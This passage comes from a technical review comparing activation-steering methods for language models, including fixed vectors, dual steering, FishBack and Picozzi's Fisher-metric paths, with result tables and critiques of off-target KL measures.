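and move a fixed Euclidean distance along v. The small constant α makes the matrix invertible.

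The equation divides the component of β along each eigenvector of the covariance by that eigenvector's eigenvalue plus α. It therefore gives the most weight to components that barely affect the prediction. If the model assigns nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", the first steps mostly push in a direction that has little effect. Eventually female words gain some probability, and the covariance begins to reflect gender.

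The path in φ is therefore only roughly straight. Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each movement in φ and β. It rose over the first steps, then fell as the prediction approached the edge of the possible region.

### Results for Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

Park and colleagues steered the language model Gemma-3-4B on three verb concepts (third person, "-ing" form and past tense) and on English to French. From 10,000 web texts, they kept the contexts in which the three most likely next tokens all belonged to the concept's word pairs and had a combined probability of at least 0.7. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a version of the caption-and-image model CLIP, on concepts including yellow to green for synthetic shapes and carrot to broccoli for photographs.

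The experiments used two vectors for each concept. The primal mean difference is the average λ of contexts with the target value minus the average λ of contexts with the base value. The dual mean difference is the same difference computed with φ. Each vector served as a fixed displacement in one method and as the probe for dual steering in the other.

They compared the methods at equal concept probability, using three measures of off-target change:

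- the total probability of the word pairs, which should stay constant;
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering;
- changes in the ranking of off-target items, with more weight on likely items and top positions.

On average, dual steering did better on all three. One text about costs to taxpayers ended with "to build and". Steering it towards third-person verbs with a fixed vector made "to" much more likely along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly to "maintains" and "operates". Steering the caption "a photo of one cat" towards dogs with a fixed vector temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the top result.

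The choice of vector affects how to interpret these results. The primal mean difference is a displacement, so it is suitable for adding to λ. The dual mean difference transforms like a probe, so adding it to λ is the type mismatch that Park and colleagues criticise. Their main plots nevertheless use the dual mean difference for both methods, which favours dual steering. A fairer test would use the primal mean difference when adding to λ and the dual mean difference for dual steering.

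In their additional results, fixed-vector steering with the primal mean difference often works well. For several concepts, it kept the total probability of the word pairs nearly constant and the off-target KL divergence low. This fits their explanation that a fixed vector works when probability stays within the pairs, which can happen when the vector raises the logits of paired words more than those of neutral ones.

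This success probably depends in part on how the contexts were selected. In both sets of contexts used to compute the primal mean difference, the word pairs receive at least 70% of the probability, so the vector points from one region where paired words dominate to another. The vector might work less well in contexts where the concept is less central to the prediction.

Park and colleagues still prefer dual steering because the ranking of off-target items can change considerably even when the KL divergence is low. However, their ranking measure can exaggerate small changes. If two items with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 swap places, the measure rises by about 0.4, even though the predictions are almost the same.

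The theorem's assumption about the probe also failed in these experiments. At the same probe reading, hidden states produced by dual steering typically had a lower concept probability than the test contexts did. The methods can still be meaningfully compared at equal concept probability, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that dual steering will perform better.

### FishBack at intermediate layers

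Wang and colleagues apply the same principle at earlier layers. They pull the softmax probe β back through the Jacobian J to get q = Jᵀβ. The least disturbing small step is then proportional to F†q, where F = JᵀGJ is the pullback metric and F† is its pseudoinverse, which inverts F only along directions that have nonzero length under F.

The experiments use a modified version of this step. Wang and colleagues found that the solved direction can have such a small component along q that reaching the desired concept probability requires impractically large steps. They therefore split the regularized solution (F + αI)⁻¹q into a part along q and a part orthogonal to it, and recombine them in fixed proportions:

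δ = c q̂ + √(1 − c²) ê

Here q̂ and ê are unit vectors along the two parts. The step always makes an angle with q of about 73° in GPT-2 Small, where c = 0.3, and 60° in Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where c = 0.5. The metric determines the direction of ê but not how far the step turns towards it.

They tested third-person, "-ing" and past-tense verb forms. Each method had to reach concept probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and they measured off-target KL divergence at the exact point where it did. They compared FishBack with five methods that add multiples of a fixed vector:

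- CAA uses a difference-in-means vector;
- ActAdd uses the difference between the hidden states for one pair of prompts;
- ITI, ReFT and Representation Surgery obtain their vectors from probes or fitted transformations.

A sixth method, the recomputed Euclidean step, moves along q and updates it at each step but leaves out ê.

The table shows each method's off-target KL divergence divided by FishBack's. Values above 1 favour FishBack. Each cell gives the median, the interquartile range and the number of cases. Results for the two larger models cover only the early and middle layers.

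| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (0.81–3.03), n = 332 | 2.22 (0.88–5.66), n = 142 | 1.77 (0.94–5.19), n = 223 |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (2.32–30.89), n = 198 | 3.50 (1.63–10.98), n = 84 | 2.93 (1.38–8.47), n = 206 |
| ITI | 2.01 (1.11–5.59), n = 337 | 3.08 (1.05–7.91), n = 113 | 3.61 (1.37–9.44), n = 193 |
| ReFT | 2.67 (1.36–8.52), n = 329 | 2.20 (0.89–5.60), n = 159 | 1.93 (0.94–5.87), n = 192 |
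| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (1.16–4.99), n = 327 | 2.75 (1.06–7.07), n = 141 | 2.11 (1.00–5.72), n = 235 |
| Recomputed Euclidean step | 1.30 (1.03–1.82), n = 366 | 1.79 (0.90–5.13), n = 236 | 2.45 (1.38–4.84), n = 165 |
| Best fixed vector for each case | 1.25 (0.75–2.63), n = 359 | 1.64 (0.75–4.35), n = 221 | 1.49 (0.89–4.29), n = 399 |

FishBack usually did better than CAA, but CAA caused less off-target change in about 30% of cases, and the middle half of the ratios includes values below 1 in all three models. CAA's mean-difference vector is therefore a strong competitor, even though it ignores the metric and is the same in every context.

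### What the FishBack comparisons isolate

The comparison with CAA shows whether a user would do better in practice with FishBack than with a simple stored vector. It doesn't isolate the effect of recomputing the direction, because CAA also gets its direction from different data and uses no metric.

The comparison with the recomputed Euclidean step better isolates the effect of the metric, because both methods start from the same q and update it during steering. FishBack's lower off-target divergence at the early and middle layers is evidence that including the metric helps. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit of choosing a new direction for each context, because both methods do that.

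On Qwen3-8B, CAA has a lower median ratio (1.77) than the recomputed Euclidean step (2.45). Recomputing a direction without accounting for the metric may therefore be worse than using a good fixed vector. But the two ratios are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of cases. Each row includes only cases in which both FishBack and that row's method reached the required concept probabilities.

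The methods also differed in how often they reached a target:

| Model and layer | FishBack | Recomputed Euclidean step | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 3 | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 91.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 8 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16 | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 6 | 75.2% | 36.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 67.9% | 22.7% | 51.7% |

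CAA reached more targets than the Euclidean step on Qwen3-8B but far fewer on Llama-3-8B. Neither method is consistently better.

Wang and colleagues say that the Euclidean step moves too slowly towards the concept on Qwen3-8B. This is surprising for small steps, because q is the direction that raises the probe's reading fastest per unit of Euclidean length. The problem must arise over longer distances, perhaps because later layers respond nonlinearly or because the probe's reading stops tracking the concept probability.

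Wang and colleagues also isolated the Jacobian's effect by keeping the same q but replacing F with the softmax metric G, as if the remaining layers passed every displacement on unchanged. This caused 1.35 to 2.72 times as much off-target divergence as FishBack in GPT-2 Small, depending on the layer, and 1.41 to 3.56 times as much in Qwen3-8B. Steering with G also reached only 13–20% of targets in Qwen3-8B and 22–37% in Llama-3-8B, where too few cases remained for a firm conclusion. Park and colleagues designed dual steering for the softmax, so this result is a reason not to use the softmax metric unchanged at earlier layers rather than a failed replication.

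### Doubts about the size of FishBack's advantage

The off-target measure leaves out the concept's word pairs, so it covers only part of what steering should preserve. Wang and colleagues selected contexts in the same way as Park and colleagues, so the paired words start with at least 70% of the probability. This contradicts the reason Wang and colleagues give for saying that the measure captures most of the off-target change, that the paired words have only a small share of the probability in their contexts.

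The measure therefore covers at most 30% of the original probability. It misses shifts between the paired words and the rest of the vocabulary. It also misses shifts from one pair to another, such as "maintain" becoming less likely and "operate" more likely while both take the right verb form, so a method could score well and still change which verb the model prefers.

In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, FishBack's advantage was rarely significant at the deepest layer tested. Wang and colleagues tested combinations of concept and competing method separately at each layer and corrected for multiple tests. In Llama-3-8B, the advantage was significant in 15 of 17 combinations at layer 8, 10 of 18 at layer 16 and 1 of 18 at layer 24. In Qwen3-8B, it was significant in 15 of 18 at layer 6, all 18 at layer 18 and 2 of 18 at layer 27. In GPT-2 Small, however, it was significant in all 18 at the deepest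 layer tested.

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of advantage at the deepest layers of the two larger models to a more even metric there, which leaves less room for improvement. They measure unevenness by the metric's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B, where the condition number fell from 18,000 at the middle layer to 2,900 at the deepest. It fits Llama-3-8B less well, because the advantage almost disappeared between layers 16 and 24 while the condition number fell only from 4,000 to 3,900.

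The fixed angle of the applied step could be another cause. Suppose the solved direction makes an angle θ with q. For a small step that produces a given rise in the probe's reading, the excess disturbance under the regularized metric is proportional to

(tan(applied angle) − tan θ)²

A step along q has an applied angle of 0°, while FishBack's step has an applied angle of 60° in the two larger models. By this standard, FishBack improves on q in those models only if tan θ is more than half of tan 60°, where θ is the angle between q and the solved direction. θ must therefore exceed 41°, which corresponds to a cosine below 0.76.

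The median cosine was 0.68 to 0.76 at the early and middle layers of these models, but 0.82 and 0.87 at the deepest layers, where the step may turn too far from q. In GPT-2 Small, where c = 0.3, the cosine has to be below 0.53, and its median was 0.13 to 0.45. This is consistent with the advantage at every layer of that model.

This explanation is tentative because the added αI pulls the solved direction towards q. The true best direction may be further from q, and a 60° step may overshoot less than the calculation suggests. One could test the explanation by setting c to the solved cosine at the deepest layers, where the solved direction already has a large component along q.

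The fixed angle also means that tests on other concepts could change the conclusion. Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because they prove that, to second order, no Euclidean step can do better than the optimal one. But the proof is about the optimal direction, which their experiments don't use.

### Picozzi's recomputed paths

Picozzi also compared Euclidean and Fisher steps, but recomputed both directions after every step. He used 216 prompts in 16 models, two of them instruction-tuned. Each path had to raise the log-odds of a preferred continuation over an alternative by 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 nats in turn, and no step could cause a KL divergence above 0.02 nats.

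The Euclidean paths accumulated about 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence as the Fisher paths. These are averages for 18 combinations of model and objective at four target sizes, and the Fisher paths did better in every one. Both methods updated their directions equally often, so the experiment measures the value of the metric and doesn't test a fixed vector.

The changes were small. Raising the log-odds by 0.4 nats takes a choice between two continuations from 50% to 60%. FishBack's targets covered a range of 3.0 nats. The large ratios might not hold for changes as large as FishBack's, because in Picozzi's earlier tests the measured advantage fell further below the prediction as steps grew.

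Accumulated divergence also differs from the divergence between the first and last predictions. Along a straight path with a constant metric, the divergences over ten equal small steps add up to a tenth of the divergence between the endpoints. A path that turns back can accumulate a large divergence even though its first and last predictions are similar. Picozzi measured the endpoint divergence separately, but the ratios of 11 to 127 are for accumulated divergence.

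These ratios are much larger than those between the recomputed Euclidean step and FishBack, which were 1.30 to 2.45. One reason may be that Picozzi counted all changes in the prediction, while Wang and colleagues left out the concept's word pairs. The experiments also differed in their objectives, step sizes and regularization, and FishBack fixed the angle of each step. The ratios therefore can't be combined into one estimate of how much the metric helps.

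### Reusing one update on new prompts

Picozzi's second experiment tests a displacement that stays the same across prompts. He used two objectives, preferring true statements and avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each objective he computed one update at about 45% of the model's depth, in three steps:

1. He averaged the direction that favoured the desired answer over four donor prompts.
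2. He adjusted this direction using the pullback metric averaged over four reference prompts, whose predictions the update was supposed to leave alone.
3. He recomputed the direction along a path until the average log-odds on the donor prompts had risen by 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 nats, then stored the total displacement.

He added this displacement unchanged to eight new prompts per objective, without computing any gradients for them. He tested two objectives and three sizes of change on BLOOM-560M, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2-1.5B, for a total of 24 settings.

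The average log-odds on the new prompts moved in the desired direction in all 24 settings. This is direct evidence that a displacement computed with an averaged metric can work in contexts not used to compute it. Each average covers eight prompts, so some individual prompts may not have responded as intended. The settings are also not independent, because they consist of eight combinations of model and objective at three doses each.

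Picozzi measured disturbance by summing the KL divergences over the tokens of a fixed continuation of each reference prompt. For the same change on the donor prompts, the Euclidean update caused 2.9 to 6.3 times as much disturbance as the update based on the reference metric. An update using a metric averaged over the donor prompts caused at least twice as much.

The donor metric is a useful control because it is also an averaged Fisher metric. Its worse result shows that the choice of contexts to average over matters, as expected if the metric varies between contexts. However, Picozzi measured disturbance on continuations of the same four prompts he had used to build the reference metric. The update was therefore best suited to the test texts, and its advantage could be smaller on other texts.

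A further experiment with GPT-2 tested larger changes. For each of 30 facts, Picozzi used one wording of the prompt to compute a displacement that raised the log-odds of a new answer by 5, then used a rule to select which later queries received the stored displacement. The Euclidean version caused 10.6 times as much divergence among the other tokens as the Fisher version. Here too, each displacement stayed fixed once computed, but it applied to only one fact, so the contexts in which it had to work were similar.

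### Averaged and recomputed directions

None of these experiments compares a vector based on an averaged metric with a direction recomputed for each context. The table shows what changes in each of the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Source of the direction | Metric | When the direction is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues: fixed vector and dual steering | Same vector | Euclidean and softmax Fisher | Never; at every step |
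| Wang and colleagues: CAA and FishBack | Mean difference and probe | None and pullback Fisher | Never; at every step |
| Wang and colleagues: Euclidean step and FishBack | Same probe | Euclidean and pullback Fisher | At every step for both |
| Picozzi: Euclidean and Fisher paths | Same objective | Euclidean and pullback Fisher | At every step for both |
| Picozzi: reusable updates | Same donor prompts | Euclidean and averaged Fisher | Same stored displacement on all new prompts |

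To measure how much worse steering works with one vector everywhere, a study would have to use the Fisher metric in both methods and vary only whether the direction is fixed or recomputed for each context. Theory doesn't determine how large the difference is in trained models.

The existing results suggest very different sizes. The transfer experiments in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* imply that a direction borrowed from another context typically causes at least six times as much KL divergence as the best one. CAA's median off-target divergence was only 1.4 to 2.2 times FishBack's. Several differences between the studies could account for this:

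- The transfer experiment used a direction from a single context, whereas CAA averages over many and can cancel variation unrelated to the concept.
- Its contexts were neutral texts on no particular subject, while Wang and colleagues kept only contexts where the model was about to produce a relevant verb.
- Its concepts were lists of words that could be likely in different contexts, while the verb forms had fixed word pairs and a fixed probe.
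- FishBack's steps were not exactly optimal, so a comparison with the true optimum could make CAA look worse.

A fixed vector may therefore work nearly as well as a recomputed direction for a grammatical concept in similar contexts, but much worse for a broad concept in varied ones.

A direct test could compare three steering directions on the same contexts: a fixed vector computed with a metric averaged over a different set of contexts, a direction computed once for each context, and a direction updated along the path. The improvement from the fixed vector to the direction computed once would show the benefit of adapting to the context. Any further improvement from updating would show how much the metric's change along the path matters.

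The study should compare all three methods on the same cases and at the same concept probability, and its results should include cases where a method fails to reach that probability. It should also report the full KL divergence alongside the off-target part, and measure both on texts not used to compute the average.

For generated text, such a test could use the fixed averaged metric of Entesari and colleagues. They prove that, for a fixed length of generated text, the gradient it gives agrees with that of the full KL divergence to first order.

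The main experiments in Park et al., Wang et al. and Picozzi don't test steering over freely generated text. The first two measured a single next-token prediction (or, for MetaCLIP-2, a choice among images), and Picozzi's reuse test followed continuations he had fixed in advance. A direction with little effect on the next token could still change later sentences, and errors could accumulate as the model processes its own steered output.

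The language models in these steering tests were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Most of the concepts were verb forms or choices between short answers. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Picozzi are preprints. Park and colleagues have published their code, but Picozzi offers his on request, so his results are harder to check independently.

The size of the benefit matters because recomputing directions takes a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues estimate that FishBack's initial calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model is equivalent to about 280 partial passes through the network for each case. Thirty steering steps add about 60 more. A stored vector, whether it comes from a mean difference or an averaged metric, requires only one addition at the chosen layer.
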